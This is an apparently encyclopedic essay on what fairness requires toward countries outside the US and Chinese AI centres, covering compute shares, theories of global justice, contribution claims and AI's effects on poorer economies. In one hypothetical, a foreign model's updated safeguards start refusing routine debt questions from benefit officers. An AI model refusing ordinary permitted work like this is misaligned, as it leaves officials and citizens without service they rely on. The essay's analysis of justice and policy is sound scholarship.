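# Justice for countries outside the leading AI centres in preparing for advanced AI

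## Who builds advanced AI, who does not, and what preparing for it involves

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People almost everywhere use these systems and are affected by them, but most governments neither build them nor have much say in the rules for them. Justice for countries outside these leading AI centres concerns what fairness requires in this situation, especially in preparing for systems far more powerful than today's. The question matters most for low- and middle-income countries, which have the least money to prepare. Some writers hold that the builders owe such countries a share of the proceeds, secure access or a say in decisions. Others reply that a company that risked its own capital owes strangers only honest trade and care not to harm them, and that governments answer to their own citizens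 first.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. "General-purpose" separates these systems from narrow ones that do a single job, such as finding eye disease in photographs of the retina. Advanced AI is a wider term that covers frontier AI and the successors researchers expect, up to and including superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and experts disagree about whether and when it will. Developers make a model by training it on huge quantities of text, code and images, and then run it for users. Both steps need compute, meaning chips and data centres, but training a frontier model takes far more of it in one place than running a model to answer a ministry's questions.

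The nearest thing to an agreed account of what advanced AI can do is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts from every region issued in July. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The experts also cite a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they increasingly work as agents, planning and acting through software tools with little supervision. The experts found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

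### Where the chips, money, models and people are

According to the United Nations Scientific Panel, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. Those shares match May 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* draws on customs records to track chips instead of clusters. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The rest of the world has roughly 18%, a larger share than in the cluster data, perhaps because many countries keep their chips in installations too small for the top 500. Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

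A country that buys AI chips only once soon falls behind. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so an order equal to 1% of one quarter's sales would equal only 0.4% of quarterly sales a year later. Hosting a data centre does not give a country control of it, either. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

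The two leading centres, the United States and China, are far from equal. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese total, according to Stanford University figures that Shimabukuro (2026) quotes. Those figures leave out state money, which would probably narrow the gap.

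China's place as a leading centre rests more on its models. According to the United Nations Scientific Panel, American institutions produced 59 "notable" models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives lower counts: 50 American, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The counts probably differ because Stanford HAI took its numbers from Epoch AI's database on 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models. Curators judge which models are notable, based on criteria such as a record result or many citations, and many of the models they include are well short of the frontier. The writer Dror Poleg used the same database to divide the estimated training compute of frontier models by country, and almost all of it belonged to models from the United States and China. Private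 firms made about nine in ten of the notable models of 2025, so company managers, not governments, make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

Skilled people are less concentrated than chips, though the counts are unreliable. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World’s 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) reports Stanford figures of 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,500 in Germany. China is missing from the top of that ranking even though it leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, so the count presumably leaves it out. *The Economist* counted first authors at NeurIPS, a leading research conference, by the country where they work, and found China and the United States well ahead, according to the bank MUFG (2026). India had the largest net outflow of AI specialists in 2025. But Stanford HAI found that the number moving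 to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which may give other countries a better chance of keeping their own.

### The countries outside

Britain, India and Malawi could all be described as having no frontier AI laboratory, but this poses quite different problems for each.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, uses Britain as its example of a capable but dependent state. The British government has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030, and it has an AI safety institute that tests AI systems and studies their risks. A consortium of British firms is building a national model. But the country's flagship AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also cannot secure continued access to American models on its own. When the US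 government forced an American developer to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, British users lost them too. Other rich places, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, have more to trade with, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC each hold at least 80% of the world market for one step in making advanced chips.

India and Brazil have incomes far below Britain's, but they have large home markets, established universities and the administrative capacity to write their own laws. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites research that lists Bangalore and São Paulo among the world's emerging AI hubs. More workers in India list AI skills on their profiles than in any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), though lawmaking there lags behind the use of AI.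 States of this size can adapt models and bargain over terms. They lack mainly the hardware to train models at the frontier and salaries high enough to keep their best researchers at home.

Poor states face much more basic obstacles. Okolo and Raji cite figures that put internet access in low-income countries at 27% of people, and by July 2025 they could find about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy. Language is another barrier. Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and the United Nations Scientific Panel records a case in which machine translation into Tigrinya turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Small size alone is less of a handicap, since Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per person in the world.

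*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides countries more crudely, by hardware, into a "Compute North" with chips for training models, a "Compute South" with chips for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. This division helps show what a country could do immediately, but it is less useful for judging how much control the country has, because control comes in degrees. Many governments now speak of "sovereign AI", which *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats as a scale from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Almost every country outside the centres falls somewhere on this scale.

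Income groups are a poor guide to which countries build advanced AI, mainly because of China. The World Bank groups economies by national income per person. Six countries, including Viet Nam and the Philippines, moved up a group in July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), but China did not. Its income per person was $14,230, according to figures reproduced by Human Progress, $145 short of the high-income line. China, one of the two leading AI centres, will therefore count as an upper-middle-income country until at least the middle of 2027.

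*The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (People's Daily, 2026), an editorial from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, argues that high income is not the same as development, and that the label would give China obligations beyond its present stage. That may be a fair point about climate finance or trade. In AI, China's ability to build frontier systems matters more than its average income, so an argument for helping countries that cannot build them does not cover China. Okolo and Raji also single out China as the exception to the concentration of AI resources in the West. "Global South" is a political label for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia, and some authors prefer "Global Majority". Both terms need the same caution, because neither separates countries that can build frontier systems from those that cannot.

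### What preparation consists of

Governments have to prepare for advanced AI before they know what to expect. The United Nations Scientific Panel calls this an evidence dilemma because governments that wait for solid evidence may get it too late to use it.

- Testing means finding out what a model can do, and where it fails, before a hospital or a tax office relies on it. At present companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Tests in English can miss faults as well, since models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.
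- Security means repairing software before attackers break into it. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can use the same skill, and developers at first gave the strongest of these models only to selected organisations.
- Laws settle who pays when an AI agent causes a loss, and what companies must report. Providers of high-risk systems in the European Union, for example, will have to report serious incidents.
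- Economic cushioning covers support for people who lose work, retraining, and a tax system that still raises money if income shifts from wages to profits.
- Emergency response is the plan for the day a model fails or the supplier switches it off. It may be as humble as a second supplier and a few officials who remember how to do the job by hand.
- International rules deal with what no country can manage alone, such as common testing standards and limits on the most dangerous uses.

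A government with enough money and competent officials can do much of this preparation by itself, such as passing liability laws and saving for a bad year. But it needs the developer's cooperation to properly test a closed model, one whose inner workings the developer keeps private. To bind foreign companies to safety standards, it needs the help of the governments that have power over them.

### Distributive, procedural and corrective justice

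In a hypothetical state of a million people, banks use a foreign company's model to screen payments for fraud, and ministries use the same model to sort benefit claims. The state could not have built the model and cannot inspect it. On most days the arrangement works well and saves money. The United Nations Scientific Panel found that most UN member states similarly depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

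Distributive justice is fairness in how benefits and burdens are divided. In the small state, citizens get quicker decisions and some clerks lose their jobs, while the fees go abroad, where another government taxes the profits. On one view, the state has no complaint about this division because it is better off than it was without the model. Another view compares how much each side gains, or how badly each needs the money, so a deal that helps everyone can still be unfair.

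Procedural justice is fairness in how people make decisions and who takes part. Suppose the company changes the model's safeguards, and the model starts refusing questions that benefit officers ask every day about debt. The ministry finds out when the queue backs up. Even if the new safeguards are wise, the ministry has a procedural complaint, because the company neither consulted nor warned it about a change to a service its citizens rely on.

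Corrective justice concerns what those who cause harm owe to those they harm. Suppose a faulty update leads the banks to freeze thousands of sound accounts for a week, and shops cannot pay their suppliers. The company released the update, but the banks kept no backup and the regulator let them all depend on one provider. All three contributed to the harm, and the contract may cap what the company has to pay.

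Satisfying one kind of claim may not satisfy the others. If the company gave the model away, most of the complaint about fees would disappear, but the ministry would still have no warning of the next change. Similarly, a seat on the company's advisory board would not compensate a shopkeeper for the lost week.

A state whose banks and ministries signed contracts for AI can fairly be said to have chosen the consequences if it had decent alternatives. They could have kept their old software or used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. With an open-weight model, sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot cut off access, though a user can also remove the safeguards. This argument weakens as the alternatives get worse, for instance if foreign banks refuse to deal with a bank whose fraud screening is out of date. It also doesn't apply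 to a neighbouring state that bought nothing and was never asked for its consent, but still suffers when criminals use the same model against its hospitals.

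## Whether duties of fairness cross borders

A shopkeeper who loses a week's trade because of a foreign company's faulty update has a complaint against that company, and few people would reject it because the company is foreign. Far more would dispute that the shopkeeper's country has a claim to part of the company's profits in a normal year. Most people accept that the rich should support the poor through taxes within a state, but philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people in different states have similar duties to each other. If they do not, much of what poorer countries ask for in AI is an appeal to generosity or an opening bid in a negotiation, not a claim of justice.

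### Theories that confine distributive justice to the state

The American philosopher John Rawls set the terms of the debate in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle permits inequalities of income and wealth only when they work to the advantage of the worst-off group in society. He meant it for a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he drew up eight principles for relations between countries, or "peoples", among them keeping treaties, honouring human rights, and helping societies too poor or badly governed to sustain decent institutions. None of the eight limits how much richer one people may be than another. Drawing on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), one can put his reasoning like this:

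1. Demanding principles of distribution apply to the powerful institutions that members of a society share, and no comparable institutions exist above states.
2. A country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on its own choices about saving, education and population, which other countries should respect.
3. So well-ordered countries owe struggling ones assistance until these can govern themselves decently. After that they owe no further transfers, however wide the gap.

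Thomas Nagel argued in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) that people owe one another fair shares only when a common government forces rules on them and claims to act in their name. No international body does both, so for Nagel the gap between an American's income and a Malawian's is not unjust. He still accepted a humanitarian duty to protect people anywhere from starvation and violence.

On Nagel's view, the American government would have to share the gains from AI fairly among Americans, but it would owe only protection from destitution to a clerk in Malawi who loses her job to an American model. Rawls would go somewhat further and want Malawi to receive help until it could run decent institutions. Today that help might include trained officials and technical advice as well as money. Neither would ask the United States to narrow its lead over Britain for the sake of equality.

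Rawls did, however, count inequality between peoples as unjust when it spoils their relations, for instance when one of them is too weak to negotiate treaties as an equal. Advanced AI could create this kind of inequality without making anyone poorer, if a few governments became far better than the rest at planning, spying and bargaining. So even a follower of Rawls may have to care how far ahead the leading centres get.

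Critics have attacked both of Rawls's premises. Kok-Chor Tan objects to Rawls's tolerance of some undemocratic countries, where people can end up poor through policies they did not choose. *Global justice without end?* accepts that assistance should have a cut-off, but places it at an adequate standard of living, well above subsistence. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel deny that coercion stops at the border. They argue that a country cannot in practice reject the World Trade Organization's rules, because it would lose its markets.

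The same objection applies to AI. When the American government forced a developer to withdraw two models in June 2026, it cut off users abroad who can't vote in American elections. Nagel could answer that the government never claimed to act in their name. That is hard to accept, because a government could then reduce what it owes foreigners simply by ignoring them. A better defence is that the remedy for wrongful coercion is to stop coercing. If it was wrong to cut off British users, they should get their access back, but it doesn't follow that Britain and America must equalise their incomes.

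### Theories that extend it to the whole world

Charles Beitz accepted most of Rawls's theory and rejected its limit. His argument, from 1979, runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles of distributive justice apply wherever people cooperate under rules that divide the gains.
2. World trade and investment now amount to such a scheme.
3. So the difference principle applies to the whole world, and global institutions should do as much as they can for the worst-off people anywhere.

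Thomas Pogge, who then held the same view, added that nationality is as much an accident of birth as race or class. He argued that Rawls, who would not let race or class determine how well a person lives, had no reason to let nationality do so.

Beitz's view would require governments to write the rules on patents, chip exports and taxes on AI profits so that the world's poorest people did as well as possible, not just reached some minimum. The duty would be owed to individuals rather than governments, so a poor family in Ohio would count as much as an equally poor one in Malawi, and a rich investor in Lagos would have no claim.

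Brian Barry objected that trade benefits both sides without making them partners in a common enterprise, citing the old spice trade between East and West. AI fits Beitz's argument better than spices did, because a frontier model depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, minerals from central Africa and data labelling in Nairobi, all under patent and trade rules that most governments have adopted. Still, this may be only a long chain of purchases rather than a common enterprise. Cohen and Sabel take a middle position, on which fellow citizens owe one another equality while global rule-makers owe "inclusion" to everyone who lives under their rules. Inclusion requires the rule-makers to take everyone's interests into account, but not to give everyone an equal share.

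Simon Caney thinks this focus on institutions is a mistake. He imagines two societies, one rich and one poor, that know of each other but have never had any contact. Two people, one in each, have the same talents and needs, and work equally hard. The one in the rich society gets far more, and Caney can find nothing she has done to deserve it. He concludes that people have claims to equal opportunity simply as human beings. For AI, this means a country that has never sold a mineral to an AI company or bought a subscription would have the same claim as one heavily involved in the supply chain.

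The usual objection to Caney uses a story about Atlantis. The island rises from the sea into a perfectly just world, and its people each own a few diamonds, which make them richer than everyone else. Few people think the Atlanteans would have to share the diamonds, but many would expect them to share a cure for malaria if they had brought that instead. Others need the cure much more than the diamonds, which suggests that need explains the duty better than equality does.

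### Harm and need

In *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, Singer argued from need alone. He wrote it in November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He noted that Britain had given £14.75 million for the refugees and had already spent over £275 million on developing Concorde. Singer argued that suffering and death from such causes are bad, and that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it, just as a passer-by ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it means muddy clothes. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up luxuries, so on his view they ought to give, and it is wrong not to. He held that the distance between giver and recipient makes no difference in itself, and neither does the presence of other people who could help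 and don't.

Singer's conclusion would apply to AI companies and their owners whether or not AI had anything to do with the poverty. But it gives poorer countries no special claim to AI. If a million dollars saves more lives through vaccines than through a chatbot for clinics, it should go on vaccines. The most common objection is that Singer asks too much, because there is always another person to save. Rawls's cut-off avoids that problem but leaves inequality above it unaddressed.

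Pogge later developed a different argument, which relies only on the duty not to harm:

1. It is wrong to impose institutions on people that foreseeably leave their human rights unfulfilled, if a better design is feasible.
2. Rich countries, together with the rulers of many poor ones, impose such institutions. International law, for example, lets whoever seizes power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and misrule.
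3. So the citizens of rich countries are harming the poor, and they owe them reform as a matter of justice, not charity.

Mathias Risse replied in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005) that the global order deserves credit for considerable improvements in human well-being. Most people in history were poor, so if harm means leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been, it is hard to show that the order has harmed the poor. Pogge instead compares how people fare now with how they would fare under just institutions, meaning those that fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), Pogge added that people alive today are responsible only for the system's recent design. Alan Patten thinks Pogge's comparison assumes its conclusion, since failing to bring about justice is different from causing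 harm. Cohen points out that geography and domestic politics also help to explain poverty, which makes it hard to say how much of it the global rules cause.

These disputes about causes make Pogge's argument difficult to apply to the past. It may be easier to apply to AI, because governments are still writing many of the rules and can compare a proposal with its alternatives before anyone depends on it. If two versions of a rule would serve its purpose equally well but one would foreseeably push more people into severe poverty, choosing that version would be wrong under Pogge's principle.

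*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) similarly argues that existing global practices are unjust, and that this creates duties to share the benefits of advanced technology widely. It draws on Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who helps sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. That is plausible, but when responsibility is spread over companies, international bodies and millions of citizens, it is hard to determine what any one of them owes.

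### Applying the theories to AI

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022), the best-known attempt to apply Rawls to AI, considers justice only within one society. It argues that courts, welfare offices and lenders now run partly on AI, and that Rawls's principles apply to this AI because these institutions belong to the "basic structure" the principles govern. On this view, an AI system should leave the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would, not merely improve on the practice it replaces. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, also argues that those who develop and deploy these systems must test them first and explain in plain terms how they perform.

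Gabriel gives two grounds for bringing AI under these principles, and they extend abroad to different degrees. One is that the systems have profound effects on people's lives. A foreign model that sorts benefit claims in a small state certainly has such effects, but the institution it serves belongs to that state, so the duty to treat the worst-off claimants well falls first on their own government. The developer's duties to test and explain the model seem to apply wherever it is used, because the ministry using it cannot justify its decisions to citizens without that testing and explanation.

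The other ground is what Rawls called background justice. Many transactions, each fair in itself, can add up to so much inequality that the weaker side can no longer meaningfully refuse. Gabriel cites Miriam Ronzoni, who asked whether the global order has this problem. A hundred governments might each sign a sensible contract for foreign AI and find ten years later that none of them can withdraw. If the global order does have this problem, Gabriel's reasoning applies across borders, but it supports building international institutions that keep later bargains fair. A worldwide difference principle would need a further argument.

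*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) uses the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. This approach measures how people fare by what they can actually do and be, because the same resources help some people more than others. A free AI model is of little use to someone who has no electricity or whose language it handles badly. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life of dignity requires, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and she holds that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each.

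Sahebi and Formosa go through her list and conclude that AI puts "downward pressure" on many of these capabilities in poorer countries, through polluted mining areas, traumatic labelling work, surveillance and manipulated elections. They make a good case that these harms exist and fall on people already near the threshold. They are less convincing on the overall balance, because they neither measure this pressure nor weigh it against better diagnosis or schooling for the same people. They also accept that thresholds are hard to set, and they leave open whether AI is any worse than comparable industries. Sen objects to a fixed list because he thinks people should settle their priorities through public debate.

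Lawyers can avoid some of the philosophy by pointing to treaties governments have already signed. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) argues that closing the AI divide is a duty under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. In Article 2(1), states promise to work towards the covenant's rights with the resources they have, including through international assistance and cooperation. The paper argues that because AI is scientific progress, states able to help others benefit from it must cooperate to do so. It proposes judging any arrangement by who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds lasting skills and institutions.

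A government can't dismiss this argument as someone else's philosophy. But the United States signed the covenant in 1977 and never ratified it, while China ratified it in 2001, so the covenant binds only one of the two leading centres. It places duties on states, not companies. Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their own scientific work. The promise to make progress with available resources doesn't specify how much to give. The argument is probably stronger as a reason not to block other countries' access to science than as a demand for a particular sum.

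### Whether poorer countries have earned a share

Some advocates argue from contribution rather than need or equality. They say that people who help make something deserve a share of what it earns, and that people in poorer countries supply minerals, labour and data for AI. In a related argument, Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* urges African governments to look beyond whether an AI system treats cases alike and ask who owns the infrastructure, controls the data and captures the value.

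People in countries outside the leading AI centres do contribute to AI. Sahebi and Formosa report that 37 of the 237 smelters and refiners that the chip designer Nvidia listed in its supply chain in 2024 sourced minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. Others process tin from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual material to make ChatGPT safer. Venezuelans do similar piecework for online platforms, with little legal protection and few other jobs available.

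Its size is much harder to establish. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that poorer countries lost $242 trillion through unequal exchange between 1990 and 2015, but that figure covers all trade, values it at rich-country prices, and ends years before the AI boom. As a rough calculation for labelling, a hundred thousand people working 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour would cost $400 million, or about 0.14% of private investment in American AI in 2025. Even at ten times the wage, the share would be 1.4%.

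Price may be a poor measure of contribution, because it depends on how easily a buyer can find another supplier. ASML earns a great deal from each machine because it has almost no rivals, while a data labeller in Nairobi competes with millions of people. The main alternative, asking what would happen without the input, doesn't yield a fair percentage either. Chips can't be made without certain minerals, electricity or clean water, so this method would absurdly let each supplier claim nearly the whole product.

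Paying countries by their share of training data would also give almost nothing to speakers of small languages such as Tigrinya, who already get the worst service from AI. More than half of online content is in English, although the world has over 7,000 languages. Counting content by language understates what Indians, Nigerians and Kenyans contribute, since many of them write in English. Paying countries for their minerals would reward the Congo but leave out many countries that are just as poor and have no relevant mines.

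Payment normally settles a debt of this kind. A builder who was paid the agreed price for a shop cannot claim a share of its revenue each year. Payment settles the debt as long as the seller had the right to sell, had decent alternatives and knew the risks, and the deal did not harm anyone outside it. Several of the dealings behind AI fail one of these conditions.

- Developers trained models on the writing and pictures of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. The complaint is just as good in London as in Lagos.
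- Armed groups or corrupt officials may have sold minerals that were not theirs. Leif Wenar argues that a country's resources belong to its people, so a buyer who pays a usurper has paid a thief.
- Tin mining has damaged farms, reefs and fish stocks on Bangka and Belitung, and the residents who lost them were not parties to the sale.
- Labellers may have agreed to traumatic work because they had nothing better, without knowing what it would do to them.

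Each of these wrongs gives particular people a claim to a remedy, such as back pay, compensation or treatment, but none clearly entitles a whole country to a share of all future AI profits. Mining is no basis for a claim against AI in particular, since phones and fridges need minerals too, as Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge.

A labelling job can be better than no job and still be underpaid, and the calculation above suggests that AI companies could afford to pay several times more. This is a simpler reply than Sahebi and Formosa's to the defence, often made for the companies, that labelling brings income to people who would otherwise have none. They reply that most of the gains still go to rich countries, that AI may soon do these jobs, and that repetitive work erodes skills. These are reasons to expect inequality to grow, but they do not show that employers paid workers less than they owed,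 and the worry about losing the jobs assumes that they are worth having.

A broader version of the argument starts from common ownership of the earth. Hillel Steiner proposes that those who take more than an equal share of natural resources should pay into a global fund. For AI, this would support some payment for minerals, land and perhaps energy. It would leave most of the industry's income untouched, because most of the value of a chip or a model comes from human ingenuity.

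### What developers are entitled to keep

Robert Nozick gave the classic defence of keeping what one earns in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people own what they acquired justly or received through voluntary exchange. An AI company bought its chips, hired its engineers at agreed salaries and risked its investors' money, and its customers chose to pay. On this view, the income belongs to the company, and taking part of it to achieve a preferred distribution of wealth violates its rights. More recent writers in this tradition, such as Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan, also predict that secure property and economic freedom would do more for the world's poor than redistribution.

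Rawls's followers reply that a theory of justice has to settle how far property rights extend, including how long patents last and how high taxes are, so a company can't treat those rights as prior to the theory. Even if we accept Nozick's premises, his theory protects only holdings with a just history, and it calls for rectification where past holdings were unjust. Developers who used data without permission, or minerals from armed groups, cannot defend everything they own on these grounds.

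Nozick's view also has a consequence that poorer countries might welcome. If a company may sell its property to any willing buyer, a government that forbids the sale of chips or models to foreigners interferes with the company's rights. A consistent libertarian would need a strong reason, such as a real threat to others' safety, to support export controls. Fewer controls would help only countries that can afford to buy the chips or models.

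AI companies already pay taxes that support poor people at home. Anyone who accepts those taxes has conceded that ownership does not rule out redistribution. They can still refuse to help Malawi, but only on the ground that Malawians are foreigners, and to defend that they need the arguments of Rawls and Nagel rather than Nozick's.

### Where the theories agree

Everyone in this debate, whatever their view of inequality, accepts that people must not wrongfully harm foreigners. A developer may not sell a foreign hospital a translation system that the developer knows mixes up medicines, and a government may not use AI to sabotage its neighbour's power grid. It is less clear what this duty requires when harm is only possible (see "Exposing countries to dangers they did not choose").

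Philosophers agree nearly as widely that severe need should be relieved. Singer, Pogge, Beitz and Caney insist on it, Rawls includes it in his duty of assistance, and Nagel accepts it as a demand of humanity. Strict libertarians are the exception, since they may praise aid but deny that anyone can enforce it. If advanced AI makes it cheap to predict a famine or design a vaccine, almost all of these philosophers would agree that those who control it should not leave people to die for lack of access to it.

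Some developing countries share the duty of rich countries to relieve need. Ó Laoghaire (2024), in *The Middle-Income Kingdom*, objects to sorting states into developed ones that owe help and developing ones that receive it. He argues that a state's duties grow with how securely it can provide minimally decent justice at home, and that states that cannot provide it at all have the strongest claims to help. China and other better-off developing countries therefore already owe a good deal to the least developed ones.

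The agreement among these theories helps some countries far more than others. Malawi can ask for relief from severe need on almost any of them. India can do the same for its poorest citizens, but it can claim a further share of the gains only if Beitz or Caney is right, or if it can prove that its people contributed and were not properly paid. Britain is too rich to gain much from any theory about fair shares, so its case for secure access to American models has to rest on treaties, contracts and fair procedure.

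## What advanced AI could do to poorer economies

What poorer countries can claim from AI's builders depends partly on how AI affects their economies. If AI left Malawi destitute, almost any theory of justice would call for relief. If Malawi became slightly richer while the United States became much richer, the wider gap would be unjust only under some theories. Both outcomes are possible, because AI can undercut the cheap labour that poorer countries sell and also supply the expertise they lack.

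### Losing the advantage of cheap labour

Countries tend to export what they can make relatively cheaply, which economists call their comparative advantage. Poorer countries have many workers and little machinery, so they often export clothes, assembled electronics or telephone support, and they win these orders because their wages are low. When software can do the job, wages matter much less, because a subscription costs about the same in the Philippines as in Britain. The payment then goes to the owners of the model, the data centre and the chips.

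Suppose a call centre in a poorer country answers customers' questions for an American telephone company, which pays it $8 million a year. (The figures are invented.) The centre spends $5 million on wages for 1,000 staff and $2 million on local costs such as rent and electricity, and its local owner makes a profit of $1 million. The government taxes wages at 15% and profits at 25%. The centre then replaces 900 of its staff with a foreign AI subscription costing $2 million a year, and moves to an office that costs half as much to run.

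| $ million a year | Before AI | AI, same contract | AI, contract falls to $4 million | Client buys AI directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other local costs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Owner's profit before tax | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tax on wages and profit | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Foreign exchange, after paying for AI | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

At first the owner gains most of what the staff lose, and the government collects a little more tax. This probably won't last, because rival centres can buy the same subscription and offer the client a lower price. Once the contract falls to $4 million, the country keeps only a quarter of the foreign exchange it used to earn, and it earns none if the client buys the AI directly. The country needs foreign exchange to buy fuel and medicines and to repay foreign debts.

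These figures somewhat overstate the loss, since most of the dismissed staff will find other work. If each of them earned $2,000 a year elsewhere, they would recover $1.8 million of the $4.5 million in lost wages. But a job such as selling phone credit at a market stall would not replace the dollars that their old work brought into the country.

The result is different if the call centre serves a local bank. Replacing the 900 staff saves the bank $2.5 million a year after it pays for the subscription. The country now sends $2 million abroad that it used to keep, but it still gains overall if the former staff together produce more than that in other work, which is about $2,200 each. They might not in a country with few other jobs.

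Nobody in this example has cheated anyone. A client may change suppliers, and it normally owes the old one only what the contract requires. A country that loses its call centres this way has no complaint against the client, so it would have to base any claim on need or on unfair trade rules.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a more general version of this argument in 2021. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) relies on it heavily. Poorer countries have traditionally developed by making labour-intensive goods for export. Automation reduces the demand for their labour, and companies may bring the work back to rich countries ("reshoring"). The poorer countries' terms of trade then get worse, so the same exports buy fewer imports. If a shirt once paid for two litres of diesel and now pays for one, a country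 that makes shirts has become poorer, even if the world produces more. Rich countries lose jobs to automation too, but their residents own much more of the capital that replaces the workers.

Besides paying wages, factories let workers and managers learn by doing, explains *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders. It adds that productivity in manufacturing tends to catch up with the world's best even in badly governed countries. Few other industries catch up in this way. This route to development was already narrowing before modern AI, since from 1990 to 2018 the catching up took place mostly in small formal sectors, with few benefits for the wider economy. Some economists hoped that services could replace factories, but call centres, data entry and basic coding are easier to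 automate than sewing because automating them does not require robots.

So far there is little sign of mass job losses in poorer countries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, ChatGPT displaced far more work in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones. Employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, though possibly for other reasons. In South Asia, however, the World Bank found that generative AI is reshaping jobs especially at globally connected firms, where any loss of export work would probably show up first.

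Korinek and Stiglitz also expected the new technologies to reduce the need for natural resources, the other main export of many poorer countries. For some minerals, the opposite has happened. *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that some African countries are benefiting from surging prices for minerals used in AI. This money may not reach most of their people, because rulers funded by mineral revenue can buy support instead of earning it. Rethink Priorities notes that a boom in rare-earth mining for Chinese chipmakers directly financed Myanmar's military regime after the 2021 coup.

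### Expertise where experts are scarce

A program that reads chest X-rays can do more good in a rural clinic that has never had a radiologist than in a rich country where radiologists already do this work, even if the program is less accurate than a specialist. Without it, the clinic's staff may have to guess. The World Bank bases much of its optimism on AI's ability to perform tasks that normally need trained people, whom poorer countries lack.

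*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), collects some of the evidence from Africa. In a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya, clinicians with AI support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In another study, farmers who received AI advice by text message had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher incomes over one season than similar farmers without it. That study matched farmers instead of assigning them at random, so those who used the advice may have been more motivated to begin with. If every farmer in a district grew more, local prices might also fall, offsetting part of the extra income.

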